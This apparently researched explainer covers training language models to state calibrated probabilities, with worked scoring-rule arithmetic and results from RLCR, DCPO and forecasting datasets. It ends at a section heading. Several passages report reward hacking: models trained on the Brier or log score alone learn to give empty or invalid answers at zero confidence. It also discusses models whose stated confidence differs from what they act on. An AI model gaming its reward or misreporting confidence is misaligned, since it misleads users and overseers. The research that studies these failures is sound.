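# Training AI systems for calibrated belief with forecasting rewards and reasoning scores

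## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Language models can attach a probability to a claim, and developers can train them to make those probabilities more accurate. Most directly, developers can ask a model how likely an event is, compare the answer with what happened, and reward the model for coming close. They can also reward habits of reasoning that tend to produce accurate probabilities, which allows training on questions whose answers nobody can look up. Supporters hope this will produce AI systems whose judgement people can rely on when the evidence is mixed and opinions are heated.

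### A comment and a longer account

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on how advanced AI could change society, suggested both methods in one sentence of a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), a LessWrong forum post about why people come to believe what they would like to be true. He suggested building AI agents whose only drives, beyond the text prediction that language models learn first, are to do well in comprehensive forecasting tournaments or prediction markets. A tournament ranks its entrants by the accuracy of their probabilities. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

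Shulman's alternative was to have agents reason in ways that score well on classifiers, which are programs that sort or grade their inputs. Developers would build these classifiers from the habits of reasoning that lead to good predictions. He wanted the habits to hold up under adversarial pressure, so that an AI that has to follow them would find it harder to believe or defend something false, even if someone had optimised it to do so.

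He gave a fuller account in July 2024, in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The method he described starts with a model whose training data stop at a known date. If the model has read nothing written after 2021, a trainer can ask it what happened in 2022 and 2023 and grade the answers immediately. Before answering, the model can reason in writing, search for information, or write code to simulate part of the problem. Training then strengthens whichever procedures give accurate forecasts, provided that the outcomes do not leak into the model.

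For the next step, Shulman borrows constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic developed to make its models follow written principles. People write a rule in ordinary language, and a second AI model judges which of two answers follows it better. Shulman would write rules for good reasoning, check which ones lead to right answers on questions whose answers are known, and test them against an AI that is trying to deceive. The rules that pass could then guide reasoning on harder questions, including philosophical ones. He proposes this step on the large condition that developers have already solved other problems of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

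One of his examples shows how a checkable question can replace one that is hard to check. A newspaper article can mislead its readers using only true statements, and people will argue over whether a given article does so. But a researcher can measure whether the article leaves readers with false beliefs about matters of record, such as the government's figures for wheat production in Iowa.

Shulman wants unbiased estimates on questions that data will never settle completely. A disputed claim may most reasonably be judged 70% likely, while people with an interest in the matter talk and act as though the figure were 100% or 0%. He expects that if computer scientists of the left and of the right each trained a model for predictive accuracy, and each examined its internal workings to find which claims it represents as true, the models would agree. Outsiders could then take the agreement as a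 reason for trust. He compares this to scientists of every religion reaching the same conclusions about dinosaurs and plate tectonics. The analogy is weakest for the questions that data can't settle, because geologists can keep collecting evidence. Two models trained on similar text might also agree because they share the same mistakes.

### Why accurate beliefs might need deliberate training

In his post, Byrnes gives a theory of how desires distort beliefs that explains why a forecasting reward might help. He describes the brain as two learning systems working together. One builds a model of the world by predicting the next sensory input and correcting its errors. Someone who opens an empty wallet therefore learns that it is empty, however much they hoped for cash. The other chooses actions and directs attention, and it favours thoughts that feel good.

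The second system can mislead the first by choosing what information it receives. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty, and avoid thinking about what he was doing. His world-model would learn from those stories in the normal way, and he would come to hold the belief strongly and sincerely. Similarly, the thought of a plan failing is unpleasant, so people stop looking for faults in their own plans at the first excuse.

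Byrnes suspects that any AI able to direct its own thinking will have this weakness to some degree. He also doubts that an AI without this ability could do innovative science. All of this is conjecture based on a theory of the brain. Charlie Steiner, a reader of the post, objected that an AI might evaluate the same thought differently when planning and when looking for problems, which would remove the conflict. Byrnes did not rule that out but guessed, with low confidence, that it would not work.

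His more useful point for the proposal is that motivated reasoning distorts beliefs less when people soon suffer for their mistakes. Few people fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are wrong. Motivated reasoning does far more damage in politics, where a mistaken belief usually has no immediate consequences for the believer. A forecasting reward would give errors on political questions a consequence too, because each one would lower a score.

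In his reply to Shulman, Byrnes called a motivation to forecast well "a perfectly good idea", though he would not want it to be an AI's only motive. He suspected that the classifiers were redundant for the kind of AI he expects. He cared about the subject because an AI that wants a great future for everyone, but is prone to wishful thinking and confirmation bias, might do something catastrophic by accident. He ranked this problem below alignment.

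Lukas Finnveden expects AI eventually to automate the work of finding things out and communicating them. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he argues that people will delegate much more of this work than they do now because software costs almost nothing to copy. They could delegate it with less fear of deception if developers knew how to train reliably truth-seeking systems. Finnveden also reasons that an AI takeover would probably result from somebody's misjudgement, since most powerful people do not want AI to seize control. He says his own probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if people held reasonable and well-calibrated beliefs about that danger.

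He also argues for starting early, because people with poor methods for finding the truth have trouble recognising better ones, and so a bad situation can persist. They may also accept a new method more readily while they still expect it to support their own opinions. Finnveden credits Shulman with many of these ideas, so Finnveden's essays develop the same line of thought and are not independent support for it.

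Byrnes first asked whether anyone needed to work on the proposal. If AI needs accurate beliefs to become transformative, meaning powerful enough to reshape the economy and society, then ordinary capability research will produce them along the way. He argued that AI could become transformative without them, since people invent things and found successful companies while holding confident, mistaken opinions on religion, politics and other matters that have no immediate consequences for them.

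The same disagreement came up under a post in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes on LessWrong. Hua argues that overconfidence in early transformative AI is a neglected and existential problem. Even a well-intentioned system could build a technology or design an institution that seemed safe but turned out to be disastrous. One commenter replied that any AI capable enough to be frightening would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and correct it. Another said that the most successful humans are mostly not the best calibrated, because calibration takes effort they could spend on something else. A third said that overconfidence would also make a hostile AI fail, because it would attempt plans that could not succeed.

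Byrnes's side of this argument is stronger on the questions that matter most for safety. An AI can learn from a few bad experiences only if it has them. A coding agent has one every time a test fails, and commercial pressure will probably make it a good judge of its own code. It gets no such practice in judging whether a new technology will cause an irreversible disaster. Finnveden draws a related contrast between building technology, where feedback is usually good, and understanding the world, where feedback is poorer and political bias matters more. Capability research may well produce accurate beliefs about building technology while understanding of the world lags. The evidence about people is weak because it consists of a general impression of successful humans, with no measurements.

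### Ten forecasts by three people

The proposal depends on measuring how good a set of probabilities is, and a forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose three people forecast rain for the same ten days. Ana gives either 80% or 20% each day. Ben knows it rains on half the days at this time of year and always says 50%. Cara sees the same signs as Ana but only ever says 100% or 0%.

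| Day | Rain? | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | Yes | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | Yes | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | No | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | No | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 7 | No | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | No | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 9 | No | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | Yes | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| **Average Brier score** | | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
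| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Ana is calibrated on these days because it rained on four of the five days to which she gave 80% and on one of the five to which she gave 20%. Ben is also calibrated, since he gave 50% to all ten days and it rained on five. Cara is not, because she gave 100% to five days and 0% to the other five, and was wrong once in each group.

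Ben's forecasts still can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic, because he gave every day the same probability, the base rate (the overall frequency of rain). He lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. There are 25 ways to pair a rainy day with a dry one. Ana gave the rainy day a higher probability in 16 of those pairs, a lower one in one pair, and the same probability as the dry day in eight. Cara's counts are identical to Ana's. Ben gave both days the same probability in all 25 pairs.

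The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. When Ana says 80%, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Over ten days she has eight scores of 0.04 and two of 0.64, an average of 0.16. Ben scores 0.25 every day. Cara scores 0 on eight days and 1 on two, an average of 0.20. She beats Ben despite her poor calibration because her ability to tell wet days from dry ones lowers her score by more than her overconfidence raises it.

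*Expected calibration error* measures calibration alone. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins of similar probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more forecasts. Cara's gap is 0.20 in both of her bins. The result depends heavily on the choice of bins. If an analyst put all ten of her forecasts into one bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency would both be 50%, and her error would be zero.

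Ten days are also too few to judge a forecaster's calibration. If the true chance of rain were exactly 80% on each of five days, it would rain on exactly four of them only about 41% of the time. A perfect forecaster would usually look miscalibrated on such a small sample, which is one reason training and testing need many questions.

*Reinforcement learning* can use these measures to train a model. The model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that high-reward outputs become more likely. For forecasting, the model usually writes a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that comes before its answer, and ends with a probability. The reward can be the Brier score with a minus sign in front, so that a higher number is better. If the event happens, an attempt that ended at 90% receives −0.01 and one that ended at 60% receives −0.16. The 90% attempt gets the higher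 reward on that question even if its confidence was unjustified. Other questions correct for this, because a 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen receives −0.81.

### Believing a probability, reporting it and wanting it to be right

This kind of reward applies to the number the model writes down, whereas Shulman's comment was about AIs that are *motivated* to have accurate beliefs. The difference is easy to overlook.

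A model's belief, in the sense that matters for safety, is the probability that guides its actions and other predictions. Its report is the probability it states, which may be different. For example, a model might write that a software fix has a 70% chance of working and then install it without testing it, which suggests that it is acting on a higher probability. Training on reports improves beliefs only to the extent that the model gains nothing by stating a different probability from the one it acts on.

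A system's motives also matter because they govern what it does before it has a probability to report. Byrnes's reader of news stories forms a sincere belief and would report it honestly if asked, but the fault lay in his choice of what to read. Similarly, two models could both report 70% when only one had looked for the document most likely to prove it wrong. A forecasting reward can influence how a model searches, since poor searches tend to lower its score, but only for the kinds of question the trainer asks.

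In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden writes that people could become far more confident in AI systems' motivation to learn and honestly report the truth than they usually are in one another's, though in some cases this would take significant progress on alignment. He would test this by checking whether the systems correctly answer questions whose answers they have never seen. Success would be good evidence about a system's beliefs and reports on questions of that type, but weaker evidence about its motives, because a model motivated by the truth and a model motivated by its score will answer a graded question in the same way.

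Shulman's comment groups two different things together as "innate drives/training signal". The training signal is a number that the developer computes, while a drive is whatever tendency the model acquires as a result, which the developer can't choose directly. Hua favours training truth-seeking AIs and thinks forecasting is a reasonable benchmark for them, but worries about a practical version of this gap, in which a model becomes good at forecasting world events yet remains badly calibrated about its own work.

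## How a scoring rule rewards honest confidence

Developers usually train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and the model states a confidence q. The expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, which doesn't depend on q. A model with a 40% chance of being right therefore gets the same average reward whether its stated confidence is 40% or 99%. Answering "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever the guess has some chance of being right.

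This arithmetic gives a model no reason either to be honest about its confidence or to exaggerate it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trace the exaggeration to the way training concentrates probability on whole responses that earned a reward. A model that has become nearly certain about what it will write stays nearly certain on questions it gets wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with a correctness-only reward, its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured only in the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

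Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured confidence as the probability a model gives to the last word of its response, such as "safe" or "unsafe". They sampled 64 responses to each question from three Qwen3 models before further training. In at least 94% of the responses, the last word had a probability above 99%, whether or not the answer was right. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows some of the time, so it is hard to teach doubt to models that almost never show it in the last word. The researchers then swapped a model's reasoning for reasoning that led to the opposite answer on another question. The model changed its answer in 92% to 100% of cases and was still almost certain. They conclude that the last word only repeats the result of the reasoning. A confidence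 that the model writes as a number avoids this problem, because the trainer can grade the number directly.

### Why the Brier and log scores favour honesty

With the negative Brier score as the reward, a right answer earns −(1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The model's stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. An honest report therefore earns a higher expected reward than any other, which makes the score strictly proper. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected reward of −0.21, reporting 90% gives −0.25, and reporting 100% gives −0.30. Small misstatements lower the expected reward very little. The reduction is 0.0025 for reporting 75% instead of 70%.

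The log score is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) in q. The slope is positive when q is below p, zero when q = p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is again highest only when the model reports q = p. The two scores differ most in how they treat extreme claims. If the chance of being right is 70%, the expected log score is −0.61 for a model that reports 70% and −1.39 for one that reports 99%. It is minus infinity for a model that reports 100%, because the model will sometimes be wrong.

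Some sensible-looking penalties don't reward honest confidence. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, the expected reward is −p + (2p − 1)q, where p is the chance of the event and q is the reported confidence. This is linear in q, so the best report is 100% whenever p is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. If the chance is 70%, the expected reward is −0.42 for reporting 70% and −0.30 for reporting 100%.

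The model isn't told p during training. It learns from the average outcome on questions that look alike to it. Ben saw no signs of rain, so every day looked alike to him and he did best by always saying 50%. The second term of the Brier formula, −p(1 − p), rewards having information that moves p away from 50%. It is −0.25 when p is 50% and −0.16 when p is 80%, which matches Ben's and Ana's averages over their ten days with the sign reversed.

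### Grading an answer and its confidence together

That second term causes a problem when a model answers questions. A weather forecaster can't choose whether it rains, but a model chooses the answer that the trainer then scores for correctness. The term −p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of zero at both p = 1 and p = 0, so a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

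Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took a model that already answered about 63% of test questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, but its Brier score and calibration error were both a perfect 0.00, because it had learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence in them.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the two rewards together. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

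c − (q − c)².

A right answer given with confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is p² − (q − p)². The best confidence is therefore still q = p, which gives an honest model an expected score of p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If it gives one answer a 60% chance and another 30%, its expected score is 0.36 for the first, 0.09 for the second, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

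The log score breaks this arrangement because it can make a deliberately wrong answer earn more than an honest one. Such an answer, given at 0% confidence, earns 0 because ln(1 − 0) = 0. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 for correctness and −0.693 for confidence, a total of −0.193. Under this rule, an honest answer earns more on average than a deliberate error only when the best available answer has more than about a 65% chance of being right.

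Damani and colleagues' theorem gives the condition under which a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one stated with the same confidence. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for stating confidence p when the answer is right, S(p, 0) the penalty when it is wrong, and λ the bonus for a right answer. Then S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) must not exceed λ for any p. The left side is the extra penalty for being right after stating low confidence, and the bonus must be at least as large. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

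The size of the bonus matters even for the Brier score. If λ were 0.5, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.06 on average, and the deliberate error would again earn more. A trainer who weights the two parts differently must recheck the condition. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the theory to bonuses that depend on the stated confidence.

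Damani and colleagues confirmed the prediction in a small experiment. They asked a model to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options after seeing between zero and five draws. The model could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with the log version, it chose the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right. When trained with the Brier version, it reached 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.02.

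On ordinary trivia questions, the log version did not collapse. It scored 59.5%, a little below the Brier version, with a calibration error of 0.07. The researchers think collapse depends on the data and the model's size. The prompts may also have mattered, since the prompt in the small experiment told the model about the invalid answer. The log score is therefore risky in this role but not certain to fail. How the scoring rules compare for forecasting is a separate question, because there the model doesn't choose the event.

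### The HotpotQA experiment

The theorem describes the best possible model, which training might not find. To test this, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. The model wrote 32 responses to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

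The researchers compared this model with a version trained only for correctness, and with several ways of adding confidence estimates after training. Two used a second language model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. A third used a probe, a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activations. A fourth took the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. The other six datasets covered trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, and none appeared in training.

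| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| with a classifier trained on the log score | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| with a classifier trained on the Brier score | 63.0% | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.33 |
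| with a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| with the probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's calibration errors, 0.37 and 0.46, equal its rates of wrong answers. A model that always gave 100% confidence would have the same errors, and nearly all of the correctness-only model's stated confidences were between 90% and 100%. Given one right and one wrong answer, the correctness-only model gave the right one higher confidence no more often than chance. RLCR did so about 69% of the time, counting ties as half, so its low calibration error did not come from giving every answer 62% confidence.

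On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and reduced calibration error by more than 90%. On the other datasets, correctness-only training made calibration worse than it was before training, whereas RLCR roughly halved the original error to 21 percentage points, which is still large for anyone relying on the model's stated confidence. On unfamiliar datasets, the model gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. Averages over datasets can also mislead. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the correctness-only model's constant near-certainty looked like good calibration.

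The reward reduced error more than the written analysis did. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09, and asking the correctness-only model to write one lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The benefit of RLCR varied with the starting model. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model from another family, error was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with correctness-only training. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

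A model trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was 0.31. This reward teaches a model to recognise whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, but gives it no incentive to distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance.

### Mathematics, and a warm-up that damaged other answers

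The case for RLCR over other methods was weaker on mathematics. Damani and colleagues trained the same starting model on 15,000 problems with numerical answers. Accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 56.1% to 72.7% with RLCR and to 72.9% with correctness-only training. Calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with correctness-only training. But the separate classifiers also reached 0.10, and they were better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones.

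The model's analyses of its own mathematical work were generic and seldom mentioned particular steps. To improve them, the researchers first trained the model to imitate 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and then applied RLCR. This *supervised warm-up* reduced calibration error to 0.08 on mathematics and from 0.25 to 0.18 on five datasets from other fields. However, accuracy on those five datasets was 43.8%, lower than with RLCR alone (50.9%) or before any training (47.8%).

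The researchers first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget what it knew. When they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding an instruction not to put numbers in the final answer when the question was unrelated to mathematics raised accuracy to 49.8%, with a calibration error of 0.21. Most of the lost accuracy came from a habit the model had learned by training on numerical answers. The scoring rule had partly compensated for this failure, because a model that expects its final answer to be wrong can still be well calibrated if it reports low confidence.

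### Training reasoning and confidence separately

Damani and colleagues' theorem implies that the best model gives up no accuracy for calibration. Ma and colleagues argue that training can still sacrifice accuracy before reaching that model. In an overconfident model, responses with higher confidence also tend to be correct more often. Making correct responses more likely therefore raises average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it. This means the gradients for accuracy and calibration point partly against each other, where a gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to improve an objective. In their proof, Ma and colleagues hold accuracy fixed when deriving the calibration gradient. Rising accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict may be milder in practice.

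Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. Training adjusts the reasoning and answer based only on correctness, and adjusts the confidence using a separate reward. The separation is incomplete because the same parameters produce both parts. The confidence reward also uses a less noisy target. The model answers each question eight times, and the target for each answer's confidence blends the share of the eight answers that were right with whether that answer was right.

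On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128. Ma and colleagues' own run of RLCR averaged 56.5% and 0.139, so the two were about equally well calibrated, but DCPO was more accurate. It is less clear how much accuracy RLCR lost, because correctness-only training reached 60.4% but only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, less than one point above RLCR. The largest loss was on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR, 40.0% with correctness-only training and stated confidence, and 41.6% with DCPO. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. Results on programming tasks were similar. On one test, accuracy was 26.7% with RLCR, 31.4% with DCPO and 32.0% with correctness-only training.

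The best evidence for separation comes from Ma and colleagues, who merged the two gradients again while keeping the rest of DCPO. Accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled to 0.258. Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler separation, training for correctness first and then applying the Brier score only to the analysis and confidence. This kept accuracy at 62.0% on HotpotQA but gave a calibration error of 0.08, worse than RLCR's 0.03. Training for correctness and calibration at the same time seems to help even when the rewards are separate.

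*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* identifies a theoretical weakness in DCPO. The method penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, which is not a proper score. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its attempts at a question but can't tell which ones, and the target gives equal weight to the group's result and the individual result. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average penalty is smallest at the more common target, so the model does best by reporting 85% confidence. A squared penalty with the same targets would be smallest at their average, which is 70%. Ma and colleagues' own proof that the confidence will be accurate assumes a strictly proper score. Their measured calibration is still good, which suggests that the flaw does limited damage on these tests, but a squared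 penalty would remove it with no obvious drawback.

*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score and has the model state its confidence twice, once in its reasoning and once in its final answer. Training uses both numbers.

### Matching a model's own consistency

A different approach trains a model to report its own uncertainty faithfully, whether or not that uncertainty is justified. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how often its responses agree. The model must then state a confidence close to that rate of agreement. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, stating 100% confidence is faithful but badly calibrated.

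The method, from Yale and Google Research, has the model attach a confidence to every sentence it writes, then predict what share of those confidences will turn out to be faithful. If F is the predicted share and G is the measured share, the accuracy of this self-assessment is Z = 1 − (F − G)². When a response is more faithful than the average for its question, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage (the amount by which it beats the average) by 1 + Z. Training therefore strengthens these responses more when the model predicted their faithfulness accurately, by up to a factor of two when the prediction is exact. Smaller rewards for correctness and ordinary calibration discourage the model from becoming faithful at the expense of being right.

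Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets, scoring faithfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 before training, 0.51 after the same reinforcement learning without the self-assessment, and 0.83 with it. The difference between 0.51 and 0.83 is their headline improvement of up to 63%. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.60, 0.77 and 0.84, so most of its gain came without the self-assessment. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 55% before training, 59% after training without the self-assessment, and 57% with it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were given special prompts but not this training, scored 0.61 and 0.70 for faithfulness.

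A Brier reward brings a model's reported confidence closer to actual outcomes, while Liu and colleagues' reward brings it closer to the level of agreement among the model's repeated answers. That agreement is only a stand-in for what the model believes, and it does not show which probability the model would act on.

### Several answers at once

A single answer with one confidence leaves out much of what a forecaster believes. A doctor who thinks appendicitis is 40% likely will want to know what accounts for the other 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to a list of distinct answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences.

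They tested lists of three answers with Qwen3-8B. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be correct, each list contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR contained 0.65, partly because they often repeated one another. The list also used 510 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 1,378 for the separate responses. The list's first choice had a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for the single-answer model, but it was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55%.

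The method did worse on a harder version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. Its first choice had a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model tended to give three confidences that added up to 100%, although the right answer appeared in fewer than 30% of its lists. The reward penalised this, but the model rarely produced anything better, so training had little else to reinforce. A proper score can fail when honest reports are too rare among the model's attempts, as the correctness-only reward did in Yaldiz and colleagues' study.

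### Direct scoring where the answer is known

Reinforcement learning is an indirect way to apply a scoring rule. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (*Narrow Decision Models*, 2026) avoid reinforcement learning for a system that assigns legal documents to the right office. Their model chooses from a fixed list and outputs a probability for every option without writing any reasoning. They show why a proper score makes reinforcement learning unnecessary for this task.

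Suppose the trainer samples option a with the model's own probability p_a and gives a reward of c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise. The standard policy-gradient method then changes the model, on average, by the sum over options of p_a(c_a − p_a)∇ln p_a, where ∇ is the gradient. Since p_a∇ln p_a equals ∇p_a, this becomes the sum of (c_a − p_a)∇p_a, which is −½ times the gradient of the Brier score, the sum of (p_a − c_a)² over all the options. When the right option is known, a trainer can compute this gradient directly and avoid sampling noise.

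Antunes and colleagues combine the log score with a quadratic score. The log score strongly corrects confident mistakes, and the bounded quadratic score stops a few mislabelled examples from dominating. The log score is safe here because the score covers every option, so the model can't get a question wrong on purpose. Reinforcement learning is still needed when the trainer sees only the result of the chosen option. It is also useful when a model reasons in text first, because the trainer can sample chains of thought but can't score every possible one.

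Yaldiz and colleagues compared the two approaches on CommonsenseQA. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model directly on the right labels, which maximises the log score. They found that this direct scoring made the models better calibrated, while correctness-only reinforcement learning with reasoning made them more accurate. Qwen3-8B reached 81.3% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.06 after supervised fine-tuning, and 83.8% with an error of 0.15 after reinforcement learning. The differences were larger for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 68.6% accuracy with an error of 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning, and 73.7% with an error of 0.24 after reinforcement learning.

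One method uses reinforcement learning for the reasoning and direct supervision for the final word, to combine the advantages of both. The supervision pushes the word's probability towards 100% when the answer is right, and pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality when it is wrong. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B kept its 73.7% accuracy and its error fell to 0.16. On a related dataset not used for training, Qwen3-8B reached 95.6% accuracy with an error of 0.02, better than supervised fine-tuning on both measures.

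The targets still encourage some overconfidence. In a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", a model that is right 60% of the time receives a target of 100% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. The average target is 80%, so this loss is lowest when the model gives its answer a probability of 80%.

### How often models guess

The experiments above used small open models and do not show how the largest developers reward confidence. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, measures part of their models' resulting behaviour. It penalises wrong answers and lets models decline to answer. To calculate a model's "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions the model failed to answer correctly and reports the share on which it guessed.

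A correctness-only reward would encourage frequent guessing, but a high rate of guessing alone isn't enough to show that such a reward caused it. The rate also doesn't measure calibration, because it reflects the model's decision to answer and includes no stated probability to compare with the outcome. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one earned, a well-calibrated model would guess whenever its chance of being right was above 50%, and it would sometimes be wrong.

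A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows much, either. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declined nearly every question it could not answer. The highest overall scores, which count both knowledge and wrong guesses, went to GPT-6 Astra (44) and Claude Fable 5.1 (43). Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 67%, which means it declined or wrongly answered about a third of the questions.

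## Making training questions from events that have resolved

Shulman's idea of grading a model on events it has not read about requires many *resolved questions*, meaning questions whose outcomes the trainer already knows. The trainer shows the model only information from before a cutoff date. The outcome can still reach the model in many other ways, and the method fails if it does.

### One question from start to finish

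In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues describe an automatic version of this process, built at the company Lightning Rod Labs. For example, one question in their follow-up paper, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), is whether the Trump administration will announce an end to or suspension of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The question's cutoff is 15 January 2026.

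The software freezes a collection of news articles at the cutoff, 15 January, and uses them to write a question about something that should be settled later. The model in training sees only articles published by that date. It writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. A separate language model, the *resolver*, reads articles published after the cutoff and decides whether the event happened. The resolver never sees the forecast, so the forecaster can't raise its reward by persuading the resolver. The software discards any question that the resolver can't settle with high confidence.

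The *Future-as-Label* set has 5,620 yes-or-no questions. The 5,120 training questions have cutoffs from 1 July 2024 to 30 January 2025, and the 500 test questions have cutoffs from 1 February 2025 onwards. The follow-up paper extends the set to 8,041 questions and to January 2026. In the extended set's training portion, 27% of the questions resolve yes. A model that learned only this base rate could assign 27% to every question and get a Brier score of 0.197, so a model has to score lower than that to show forecasting skill.

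Turtel and colleagues separate training from testing by the date of the forecast, but some questions resolve several weeks after the forecast. A training question from late January could therefore resolve in February and teach the model about the test period. Discarding unclear cases may also bias the sample toward questions where something changed, because newspapers are more likely to report that a tariff has ended than that nothing has changed.

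### Starting from the answer

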